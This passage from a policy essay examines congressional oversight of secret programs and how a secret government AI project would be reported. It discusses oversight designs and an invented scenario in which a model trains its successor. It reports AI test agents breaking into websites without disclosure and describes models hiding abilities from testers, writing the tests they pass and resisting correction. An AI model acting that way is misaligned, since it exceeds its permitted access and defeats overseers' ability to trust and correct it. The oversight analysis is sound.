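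But an opposition is usually effective because it can criticize the government in public. Opponents can demand documents, quote experts and tell voters that the government is wrong, and the government has to reply. At a secret briefing, the opposition's leaders still have a motive to challenge the government, but they can't do most of these things, and they depend on the administration for their facts.

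The two parties may also want the same secrets kept. The New Statesman (2013), reviewing Sagar's book, noted that cover-ups can benefit those in power across party lines, because exposing an abuse leads to demands for oversight that would also restrict the next government. Opposition leaders who hope to win the presidency in two years have some reason to protect its powers.

Balancing the group by party also fails to represent disagreements within both parties. In July 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's leak, the House voted on an amendment to stop the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. It failed 205 to 217, with large numbers of Democrats and Republicans on each side. All four House members of the Gang of Eight voted against it. Officials who consulted only those four would have found the parties in agreement on a question that split the House almost in half.

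The leaders may have been right, and they may have opposed the amendment because they knew more about the program than their colleagues did. But long familiarity with secret programs may also make leaders more accepting of them, and members seldom choose a party leader for their views on surveillance. Giving each party four seats is good evidence that the briefings are not a partisan device, but much weaker evidence that the eight will split the way the public would.

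### A check without consent

The practical case for briefings does not depend on the leaders speaking for the public. Officials who must explain a plan to political rivals have a reason to prepare better arguments and to drop a plan they would be ashamed to describe, and they may do so even if the rivals have no vote.

Jack Goldsmith, one of the lawyers who found the faults in the NSA program's legal basis, made a broad argument of this kind in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He wrote that judges, journalists, government lawyers, inspectors general, activists and Congress had together constrained the presidency after 2001 more than most people realized. He also thought their scrutiny strengthened the president's claim to the powers that survived it.

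His argument supports the eight leaders less than it supports the whole group of watchers, since several of the other watchers could act in public or had studied the programs in detail. In March 2004, Justice Department and FBI officials, including Goldsmith, got the NSA program changed, not the eight leaders. Still, reports that Pelosi stopped a plan to help candidates in Iraq's election suggest that a briefing alone can sometimes prevent a bad decision.

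Opposition leaders can deter a president from some decisions without agreeing to the others. A president might drop one plan because they would be furious, then carry out another that they dislike but cannot stop.

Suppose a president considers ten covert actions and drops three because of how the leaders would react. Officials brief the leaders on the other seven. The leaders support five and have doubts about two, but say little because the president can go ahead anyway. The briefings have done some good by stopping three bad plans. But someone who later reads the record will find seven briefings and no objections, and will not be able to tell which five actions the leaders supported. If the administration cites the record as consent to all seven, it will be wrong about two.

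In Harvard University's *Congressional Hearing*, a class exercise based on Sagar's book, students look for a form of oversight that is effective against abuse, credible as an independent check and legitimate as an exercise of public power. In the example of the ten plans, the briefings are fairly effective but not very credible, because outsiders cannot see the three plans that the president dropped. Their only contribution to legitimacy is that the president followed the required procedure.

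Of the five conditions, the practical defense does best on the power to refuse, because it shows that leaders can have influence without a veto. It assumes that officials describe the plan accurately, which the CIA's interrogation briefings give reason to doubt. It also depends more on what officials expect the leaders to think than on the leaders' own reasoning, so it can succeed even if the leaders deliberate little.

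### Widening the flow of information

Kitrosser looks for ways to strengthen the check. She calls the practice of informing only selected members an "information funnel" and thinks Congress has paid too little attention to its design. She argues that the group should be large and capable enough to understand a program and have a real chance of influencing it, but small enough to limit leaks and deprive the executive branch of an easy excuse for withholding information.

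On the first count, she discusses the familiar complaints about Gang of Eight briefings. She quotes a former lawyer for Republican and Democratic leaders of the intelligence committees, who wrote that those leaders never discussed the content of these briefings with her. Having a trusted lawyer nearby did not make the leaders any less isolated in this respect.

Kitrosser's main remedy is a series of funnels, in which a small group would hear about a program first and could then vote to pass some or all of the information to a larger one. Officials would have more reason to answer the first group's questions, since a dissatisfied group could vote to inform more members. The group's members would also have more reason to pay attention, because colleagues might later ask what they had done.

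If sending a program to the full committees required a majority vote of the eight, either party could block the referral, the same weakness as in Block's proposed joint committee. If any three members could refer it, the opposition could do so alone, but the president would have more reason to worry about partisan leaks.

Each further stage would bring a briefing closer to consent by adding people who can investigate, argue and eventually vote on money or legislation. How close would depend on how many of them were told before the president acted. If the full committees learned of a program a year after it began, the check on it would be stronger, but nobody beyond the first eight would have had a chance to refuse it beforehand.

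### Sharing the burden and sharing the blame

Critics suspect that limited briefings mainly serve to spread blame. The 1980 Senate report's aim to "share the President's burden" gives them some support, because "burden" can mean responsibility for a decision as well as the work of reaching it. In context, the aim was respectable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the report described the leaders as people with "special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters", and a president facing a hard choice could use their advice.

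After the NSA program became public, its defenders relied on the second meaning. Dan Bartlett, an adviser to Bush, said the briefed leaders would have been "screaming from the mountaintops" if they had thought it illegal. Senator Charles Grassley said members with real concerns had not done their job if they kept those concerns from the rest of Congress. Gonzales thought it let members "off the hook easily" to say they could do nothing about a secret program they believed was unlawful. Kitrosser, who collected these remarks, also records the critics' reply that officials had made silence a condition of the briefings. If so, the administration was treating the leaders' compliance with its own rule as evidence that they approved.

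Spreading blame too widely can also protect the person who made the decision. *Rahul Sagar's Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner* explains that the founders distrusted Congress with foreign affairs partly because responsibility could never be clearly assigned in a body with many members. A single president was supposed to be easier to hold to account. A president who answers criticism by pointing to the eight leaders who were briefed gives up some of that accountability, and when voters then blame those leaders, the leaders say they had no power to stop anything.

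Making the leaders share the blame for a program gives them more reason to ask hard questions about it, but only if they can later show what they said. Gonzales was right that the eight were not helpless. They could object in writing, as Rockefeller did, or ask whether the president had approved a policy, as Jane Harman did. But when the briefing is secret and the executive branch keeps the only notes, a cautious leader may conclude that it is safest to learn as little as possible.

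A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each person had the power to do. Voters can reasonably criticize a leader who had doubts and kept them to herself, or who never asked an obvious question. They have much less reason to hold her responsible for the program itself, which she could not have ended and the president could have ended with one order. A president who wanted the leaders to accept more responsibility could ask for their agreement before acting and drop the plan if they refused. The 1980 law allows this but does not require it.

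## How a secret government AI project would be reported to Congress

The eight leaders can question or object to a secret program only if somebody tells them about it. If the government secretly built transformative AI, no law would clearly require the president to tell them. Gang of Eight briefings exist for covert action, and training a powerful model in an American data center probably wouldn't qualify. The department running the project would mostly determine which members of Congress heard about it, and the president would choose that department.

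### Why building a model is probably not covert action

Covert action has to be aimed at influencing conditions abroad, and training a model at home does not influence them until someone uses the model or a foreign government finds out about it. Presidents do not sign findings to develop stealth aircraft, although most secret weapons are meant to gain an advantage over foreign rivals. This weakens the argument a lawyer could make that the AI project is directed abroad from the start because its purpose is to gain an advantage over China.

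Using the model could count as covert action. Suppose the CIA had it break into a rival country's data center and corrupt the AI being trained there. If the United States meant to hide its role, the president would need a finding and could report it to the eight alone. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the duty to disclose outside participants does not cover government contractors, so the finding might not mention the company that built the model. The leaders could judge the sabotage without learning what else the model could do.

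If the military's Cyber Command carried out the same attack, the eight might not be told. In 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which does not need a finding. The lawmakers who settled the text complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating whether such operations were covert action. The secretary of defense must report the most sensitive operations in writing to the armed services and appropriations committees no later than 48 hours after they take place.

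The secretary must also notify those committees every quarter about cyber capabilities developed as weapons. A model built to find and exploit flaws in software might qualify. Officials would then have to report the model because of its purpose, before anyone had used it, which is unusual.

### The channels compared

Congress has written separate reporting rules for intelligence work, military programs and nuclear programs. Several of these rules cover special access programs, which are classified programs that limit access more strictly than their classification level requires.

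| Type of work | What triggers a report | Who hears | When | Staff access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | A hidden effort to influence conditions abroad | Both intelligence committees, or only the eight | Normally before it starts | No right to bring staff to a restricted briefing |
| Other significant intelligence activity | An agency decides the activity is significant | Both intelligence committees; by custom, sometimes only their four leaders | Generally within 14 days of that decision | Committee staff, but few or none in restricted briefings |
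| Defense Department special access program | The department creates a program with extra access limits | Armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers | Normally 30 days before it starts, then yearly | Committee staff whom the department clears |
| Waived special access program | The secretary decides that including details in the reports would harm national security | Chair and ranking member of each of those committees | When the secretary leaves the details out of a report | Not guaranteed |
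| Energy Department special access program | Extra access limits on nuclear defense work | The same committees, with a similar waiver | Normally 30 days before it starts, then yearly | Committee staff whom the department clears |
| Private laboratory working with an agency | No general trigger | Nobody, unless the agency's own part falls under another rule | No deadline | The company decides |

An AI project at the NSA would probably count as an intelligence activity. A 2017 directive gives examples of activities significant enough to report to the intelligence committees, including new ways of collecting intelligence that differ sharply from earlier ones and activities likely to have a major effect on national security. A model that could read and connect millions of intercepted messages might well meet either description. But the Congressional Research Service points out that each agency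 decides which of its activities are reportable, and that the 14-day reporting period begins only after that decision.

The Pentagon would more likely run its project as a special access program under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. As a form of consent, that channel has some advantages over the Gang of Eight. The department normally has to notify four congressional committees and then wait 30 days before starting, which gives members time to object. On paper, those committees have more than 150 members, including the people who write the Pentagon's budget. But the department does not need the committees' approval, and it can start after the 30 days even if they object.

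Most members of the four defense committees would learn little about a waived program. The secretary of defense can leave information about it out of the reports and give it only to the chair and ranking member of each committee. That is at least eight people, half from each party, but none of them has to belong to the Gang of Eight. An administration could truthfully announce that it had briefed eight senior members of both parties even if it had told the Speaker and the Senate majority leader nothing. If it could choose how to classify a project, it could also influence which members heard about it.

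The Energy Department could also run a secret AI project. It has decades of experience with nuclear secrets, and its laboratories run some of the government's largest supercomputers. Its reporting rules closely follow the Pentagon's but apply to nuclear defense work. If the department ran an AI project through its civilian science programs, those rules might not apply, and Congress would have to rely on ordinary budget requests and oversight.

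A president could also brief the eight voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials sometimes use Gang of Eight briefings for very sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert action, although no statute provides for this. The leaders would then learn of the project without even the limited safeguards that Congress set for covert action briefings, such as written reasons and the 180-day review.

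### Proposals for a government project

Several authors have proposed or predicted a large government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a secret government AI project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called it "The Project" and expected it to begin by about 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might work with AI companies through something like defense contracts rather than simply seize them, and that their leading researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined members of Congress discussing the idea in private briefings but did not specify which committees would oversee the work.

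A gradual partnership of this kind could be hard for Congress to notice. A company might first let the NSA test a model, then accept security guards, then train a version for the Pentagon. Each step might look too small to count as a new program. By the time officials set up a special access program and notified the committees, the company might already have built the most important system.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Every member would then vote on whether to have such a program, even if the details remained secret, whereas most members funded the original Manhattan Project without knowing it existed. The commission also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, which would help companies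 plan but give Congress fewer chances to stop the program by withholding money.

In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a company that advises the government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. The report is mainly about protecting such a project from Chinese spying and sabotage, and keeping control of the AI itself. It also covers the risk that the project could concentrate power in the hands of a few people. Secrecy and oversight conflict over how many members of Congress should be told. Strict secrecy would favor a waived program, which very few members would know about, but those members would have to oversee the few people in control.

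Any of these projects might also depend less on money from Congress than the atomic bomb project did. An AI company can pay for much of its research from sales and investors. An agency that only had to buy access to the finished model might cover it from its current budget, and then nobody would have to ask congressional leaders for help, as Stimson did in 1944.

### What private laboratories disclose

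A company that builds a powerful model on its own has no general duty under federal law to tell Congress. Events in 2026 showed how much Congress then relies on what the company notices and chooses to reveal.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries that OpenAI had been unaware of the hack for about a week. They argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of such incidents (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Earlier that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

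Companies sometimes brief Congress voluntarily. In March Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, met privately with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee and discussed how rivals can copy advanced systems (Thomas, *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*, 2026). In April OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on new models in separate classified sessions (Anews, *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models*, 2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief lawmakers and the administration on the next generation of models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026).

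The April sessions were better suited to deliberation than many Gang of Eight briefings, because the attendees were staff who could study the subject and advise members afterwards. But the companies were describing their own products. A company working on a secret government project would normally need the agency's permission to discuss it, so a company briefing could not replace a report from the agency.

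Members also use open meetings to find out what they should be worried about. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April, their concerns included federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, models that might refuse military orders on moral grounds, and AI's energy use. Representative Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (WTOP News' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). Eight leaders first hearing about a secret project would probably not think of all these concerns on their own.

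### Briefings and secret rules in late 2026

No one has publicly confirmed that the Gang of Eight has received a briefing on frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. Such briefings are secret, so one may have taken place.

On 14 September Chuck Schumer, one of the eight, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). There have been no press reports that the briefing took place. The request shows that he thought all hundred senators needed to know about these subjects, whereas a briefing for the eight would have reached only four of them. It is unclear from the request whether he had already heard something in private.

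Senators had another source of information that week, a private briefing that Bernie Sanders planned for both parties on 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Outside experts can give members the technical advice that Jay Rockefeller lacked when he heard about the NSA program, but they can't tell members what the government is doing in secret unless they have access to that work.

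The administration was already reviewing private companies' models on terms that Congress could not easily check. In early August it began a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models. In mid-September the terms were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were demanding answers about an AI framework the White House had not published, probably the one for this review.

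The review may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that a Senate bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, officials are deciding which models the public can use, and the public cannot read the rules they apply. None of the channels for reporting secret programs clearly covers this review. Reviewing an American company's product is not covert action, and it counts as an intelligence activity only if an intelligence agency does the work.

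A classified briefing for every senator would help Congress more than a briefing for eight leaders, but voters would still not know what their senators had learned. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize Schumer for making a similar choice in 2023, when he organized nine private forums on AI as majority leader. The Senate released no comprehensive record of the forums, and several AI bills later stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them.

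Their criticism is stronger for forums on general AI policy than for a briefing on cyberattacks, where a public list of weaknesses could help an attacker. The Senate could therefore hold public hearings on how the government tests models and closed hearings on the weaknesses it finds.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. A few days earlier, he had ordered executive agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August, leads the task force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, is one of its three vice chairs, and Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

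The White House's AI task force has until around 12 February 2027 to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. That is 120 days from 15 October, when it adopted its charter after its first official meeting. At that meeting, it also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

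Press accounts name Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the recipients of the findings, but no one in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorization.

Congress could learn about the force's work through Clayton's other job as Director of National Intelligence, which requires him to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies wanted a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. If the NSA tested a model at the force's request, the committees could argue that the test was an intelligence activity they were entitled to hear about. But Clayton would be deciding how to describe work he had ordered himself,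 and he could reply that the force was only advising the president.

The charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. Such a duty would make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an incident like the takeover of the German website. But the executive branch would receive the reports, and members of Congress would see them only if the law also required officials to pass them on.

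The force has not yet reported, but it has also given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Trump and six technology companies had agreed to outside audits in a voluntary accord in September.

Democrats will take control of both chambers almost six weeks before the force's report is due. Their committee chairs can then call Clayton to testify, ask for the report and issue subpoenas if he refuses. Trump could still resist by claiming that the report is confidential advice to the president, and the courts could take months to settle that dispute.

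## Whether eight members could legitimate decisions about transformative AI

A president could brief the Gang of Eight on a secret AI project even though no law clearly requires it, and later describe the members' silence as democratic approval. Whether anyone should accept that description depends partly on how much of the project really has to stay secret and how closely it resembles the short operations for which Congress created these briefings.

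### What has to stay secret

The secret most worth stealing is usually the model's weights, the numbers it acquires during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that RAND, a research organization, found it may be impossible to protect weights from a determined state without the government's help.

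Rivalry with China gives officials another reason for secrecy, because news of an American advance might lead China to speed up its own work. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that losing the AI race would be an "economic and national security nightmare" (IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* covers his speech). But Khanna also wants a global pause on AGI and on AI that improves itself, so a politician can worry about losing to China without wanting a secret project.

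Some technical findings would be dangerous no matter who had them. Suppose testers find that a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The public should probably know that the model can do this, but not which questions produced the instructions.

The last argument for the channel is that eight informed members from both parties are better than none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that only a few dozen people would check whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects the company to bring the White House into the project, because a president already involved would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor. If the eight leaders were also told, at least four of them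 would have no political loyalty to the president.

These arguments justify less secrecy than they first seem to. Telling a member that a model exists does not give them its weights, which are protected mainly by computer security and by vetting the staff who handle them. A member could give away a new training method in a sentence, but rarely needs to know the method to decide whether a project should continue.

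Kokotajlo used to think openness would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he thinks the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. His argument is weaker for rival American companies and for developers who release their models freely, because they are less able to spy and an announcement might tell them which approach works.

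He proposes that developers guard the weights but tell the public what their systems can do. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they still used internally. They would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and let their employees criticize it in public. In *AI 2040*, a more recent policy roadmap, he and several co-authors imagine the United States and China both becoming far more open about AI research.

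### How an AI project differs from a single operation

Unlike a rescue raid, an AI project might run through several elections, but its most important choices might take only days. Leaders who accepted the project in January would not thereby have accepted a model that gained unexpected abilities in June. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the technical staff of a government project report on a regular schedule, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability from an agreed list. If the eight were briefed only every 180 days, the interval at which section 3093 requires presidents to review a restriction, much of what they knew could be out of date.

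Covert action has to be aimed abroad, but a secretly built AI system could affect citizens at home. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines mortgage applications, purchased data, security camera footage and intelligence reports to identify possible crimes, obtain warrants and decide whether to recommend prosecution. Such a system might find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A president could also use it against opponents and spare allies, and defendants find it hard to prove that the government has singled them out.

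Officials may be unable to explain how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes this problem in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The first box is secrecy, which prevents outsiders from seeing how officials make national security decisions. The second is the complexity of AI, which prevents the officials from seeing why a system recommended a particular decision. She worries, for example, that American and foreign cyber tools could clash and start an armed conflict without any person deciding to.

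In the disputes over surveillance and interrogation, members mainly complained that officials had not shared what they knew. An official briefing them on an AI project could answer every question honestly and still be wrong, because a model might hide its abilities or goals until the tests are over. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can learn to tell when people are testing them.

Kokotajlo compares the problem to the worry among some physicists, before the first atomic test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They used the laws of physics to calculate that it would not. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a large model will acquire in training. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a powerful system that its overseers wrongly believe to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended. He acknowledges that he is uncertain,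 and his prediction assumes that AI progress will be fast and mostly automated. However fast progress is, a thousand researchers are more likely to find a fault than twenty are.

The overseers might be unable to correct such a mistake once they noticed it. Voters can normally replace leaders who chose badly with others who will change course, but that helps little if a more capable AI system is already working against people's attempts to change it.

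AI could also weaken the check that worked in March 2004, when the NSA program changed because Justice Department and FBI officials were ready to resign. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants have values, a duty to obey the law and reason to fear prosecution. The government could build AI systems that always obey, and a few of them might eventually do the work of a whole department. Fewer people could then refuse an order, and the eight leaders would have to oversee a president who needed less cooperation.

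A briefing could even make the project harder to challenge. An engineer who reported a danger might hear that the leaders of both parties already knew about the project, although they knew far less about it than the engineer did.

Some secret AI projects raise fewer of these problems. A model that only sorts satellite photographs is much like the other secret equipment that Congress has long let the Pentagon develop out of public view. If AI improves gradually, officials will also have more chances to notice and fix mistakes. The objections are strongest when a system takes over AI research.

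### One hour's notice

In an invented example, the Pentagon has run a secret AI project called Cedar for two years, using money from existing accounts. On a Tuesday the project's director briefs the eight leaders for an hour. He tells them that the current model already does most of the research, and that on Friday it will start directing the training of its successor. The model will choose the training data, design the tests and decide which versions to keep. People will read its reports every day and can shut it down. He adds that the tests so far look good and that China is about six months behind. The leaders may not bring staff or take notes. Two of them ask questions, and nobody objects.

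Fully automated AI research may not be far off. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* found evidence of rapid progress toward it, but found that how much it would speed up AI and what risks it might pose are less well understood.

The leaders' authority is doubtful because their colleagues chose them to run their parties and committees, and no statute makes them responsible for deciding whether an AI system should train a more capable one.

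The eight members have the outline of the plan but lack the facts most likely to change their answer. They don't know who ran the tests, whether any engineers disagreed, how earlier models behaved, or what the project will do if the successor performs well in testing and badly afterwards. The director may not know all of this either.

An hour-long briefing gives the eight members no chance to check or clarify what they are told. A member who doubted that China was only six months behind would have nobody to ask, and one who did not know what training data was might be reluctant to say so in front of seven colleagues.

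The leaders could try to persuade the president, but they cannot veto the plan. Cedar already has its money, and the successor may be finished by the next budget. Voters will not hear about the meeting, so they cannot hold anyone responsible for it.

The Cedar briefing therefore meets none of the five conditions for consent. It might still be a weak check, for instance if the director found a flaw in the plan while preparing to explain it. But if the administration later announced that leaders of both parties had approved the plan, that would be misleading, because nobody at the briefing asked for their approval.

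### The same decision with better safeguards

Now suppose the administration tells the leaders six weeks ahead and accepts four safeguards. Each party's leaders bring three engineers with security clearances, who may examine the test results and try the model. A clerk writes minutes, and everyone present can correct them. The president promises in writing to cancel the plan if five of the eight object. After two years, the administration will publish the minutes without the sensitive technical details.

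The leaders can now deliberate. Their six engineers might discover that the model wrote half the tests it passed, and the leaders could ask for new tests before answering. Six is far fewer than the thousands of researchers Kokotajlo wants, but these engineers work for the leaders, not the project.

The leaders also have most of the available information, although nobody can tell them how the successor will behave. They can still consent, just as a patient can agree to experimental surgery if the surgeon is frank about what is unknown. But the patient agrees to only one operation, and the leaders have likewise not agreed to a successor that proves much more capable than expected or starts to train a model of its own.

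The eight members' power to refuse lasts only as long as the president keeps the promise to heed five objections. *INS v. Chadha* probably prevents Congress from giving eight members a legal veto, so no court would enforce that promise. A president who feared that China was about to catch up might break it. Each party has four of the eight seats, so five objections would also require at least one from the president's own party.

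The minutes would make the eight members more answerable by establishing who said what, which nobody could do for the CIA's 2002 briefings. That would still fall short, because within two years the successor model might have trained several more models. Voters could remove a leader who had agreed too easily, but they might have no way to undo the decision.

The safeguards make the eight leaders better judges of the plan, but the leaders still have no authority to approve it. Similarly, if Ruth's power of attorney does not cover her house, Daniel cannot validly sell it, even if he hires a surveyor and keeps careful notes. The whole Congress would have to pass a law to authorize the decision, so several proposals for overseeing government AI begin with a statute.

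### A presidential determination

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposed a law modeled on the covert action statute. The president would have to sign an "AI Determination" before the government used a high-risk AI tool. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that its use was lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk.

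Deeks's proposed law would cover tools that could start a war or use force on their own, and those that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. It would also cover any tool whose exposure could seriously damage relations with other countries. It would require the president to notify certain committees soon after signing and to keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If that was too much work for a president, cabinet members could sign instead.

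Present law has no clear trigger for reporting high-risk AI, and her proposal would create one. The president would be personally responsible for each tool, and agencies would probably have their lawyers review it first. Her outline has no exception that would let the president tell only eight leaders, although a president would probably ask for one.

Patel (2025) raises the main objection in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book in which Deeks developed her ideas. Patel points out that covert action notices suit distinct events, whereas a military AI system might run in the background all day. Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions it wanted to hear about, and members and their staff might lack the expertise to judge them. She suggests that Congress also require unclassified summaries. It already requires officials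 to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and the public has learned a good deal from them.

The timing matters more for consent. The committees would hear about the decision after the president had signed, so they could comment on it but would not share in making it.

### Approval by ordinary law

O'Keefe's proposal would keep a system switched off if Congress did nothing, whereas a president can carry out a covert action while members stay silent.

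Congress would first ban the use of certain AI systems for what he calls Protected Use Cases. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. A president who wanted to use a system for one of them would send Congress a detailed plan, with test results, safeguards and a list of who could operate the system. Congress could negotiate changes and would then vote on an ordinary bill to allow that use. Officials who willfully broke the ban and companies that willfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

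O'Keefe compares the process with the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. He argues that if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. Senators can also judge a nominee's character without a legal definition of good character, and he thinks members could assess an AI system similarly.

To help them, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office. It would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers for examining classified systems. Members could try a prototype there. The executive branch would have no control over the office.

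O'Keefe acknowledges that gridlock is a strong objection, and events in 2026 support it. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Maxwell Frost also said at the House roundtable in April that he had no faith that Congress would put sensible limits in place, WTOP News reported.

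Gridlock would do less harm under O'Keefe's rule than under the covert action law, because the ban would stay in force if Congress could not agree. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without asking Congress, since they could not otherwise show it what they were proposing. But gridlock might also block useful systems, which would tempt agencies to describe real use as a test.

Congress would also have to enact the ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto this one.

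### A board inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make a government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Her most important proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to stop the project's work.

The project's staff would have to present a safety case to the board at several checkpoints, such as before training a model and before using it inside the project to speed up research. The project could continue only if a supermajority approved. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects the project to need pauses. Junior engineers could also halt a training run at once if they saw imminent danger, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause.

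One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas an AGI project would have to follow those of the board she proposes. In 1945 the Manhattan Project had a panel of four physicists who could only give advice.

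The main objection is that a handful of experts would hold enormous power. If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, four people could approve a step that affected everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to reduce this danger by confining the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to others. She concedes that the two overlap, because fear of falling behind China could change how much risk the members accept. Their technical expertise does not qualify them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

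Choosing the experts would also be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The members would need protection from dismissal as well, since a president who could remove them at will could replace anyone who voted no.

### A joint select committee

The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents a committee drawn from both chambers as the most promising way to get action on the dangers of automated AI research. Deeks had already suggested in Just Security a joint committee on AI that would act as a think tank inside Congress, with a permanent staff and a national security subcommittee.

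Several senators want something similar. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each asked Senate leaders in September to create a bipartisan select committee. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, Senator John Hickenlooper pressed the two candidates for majority leader to set one up.

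The obvious opponents of a select committee are the people who run the existing committees. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from panels like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming House chairs have reportedly lobbied against a select panel too. Lau and colleagues note that Hakeem Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel in October and that Chuck Schumer has not taken a position. Chris Van Hollen, who lost the leadership race to Schumer, supported a joint committee.

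Luján tried to avoid this fight by proposing a committee that would coordinate the others without changing their powers. Such a committee would be easier to create but less useful. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that earlier working groups and new committees had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

Even a strong committee could not approve a project on behalf of Congress. It would mainly improve information and deliberation, because members could spend years learning the subject from staff who stayed on after elections.

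The table compares how each proposal would have affected the Cedar director's plan.

| Proposal | Effect on the plan for the model to train its successor |
|---|---|
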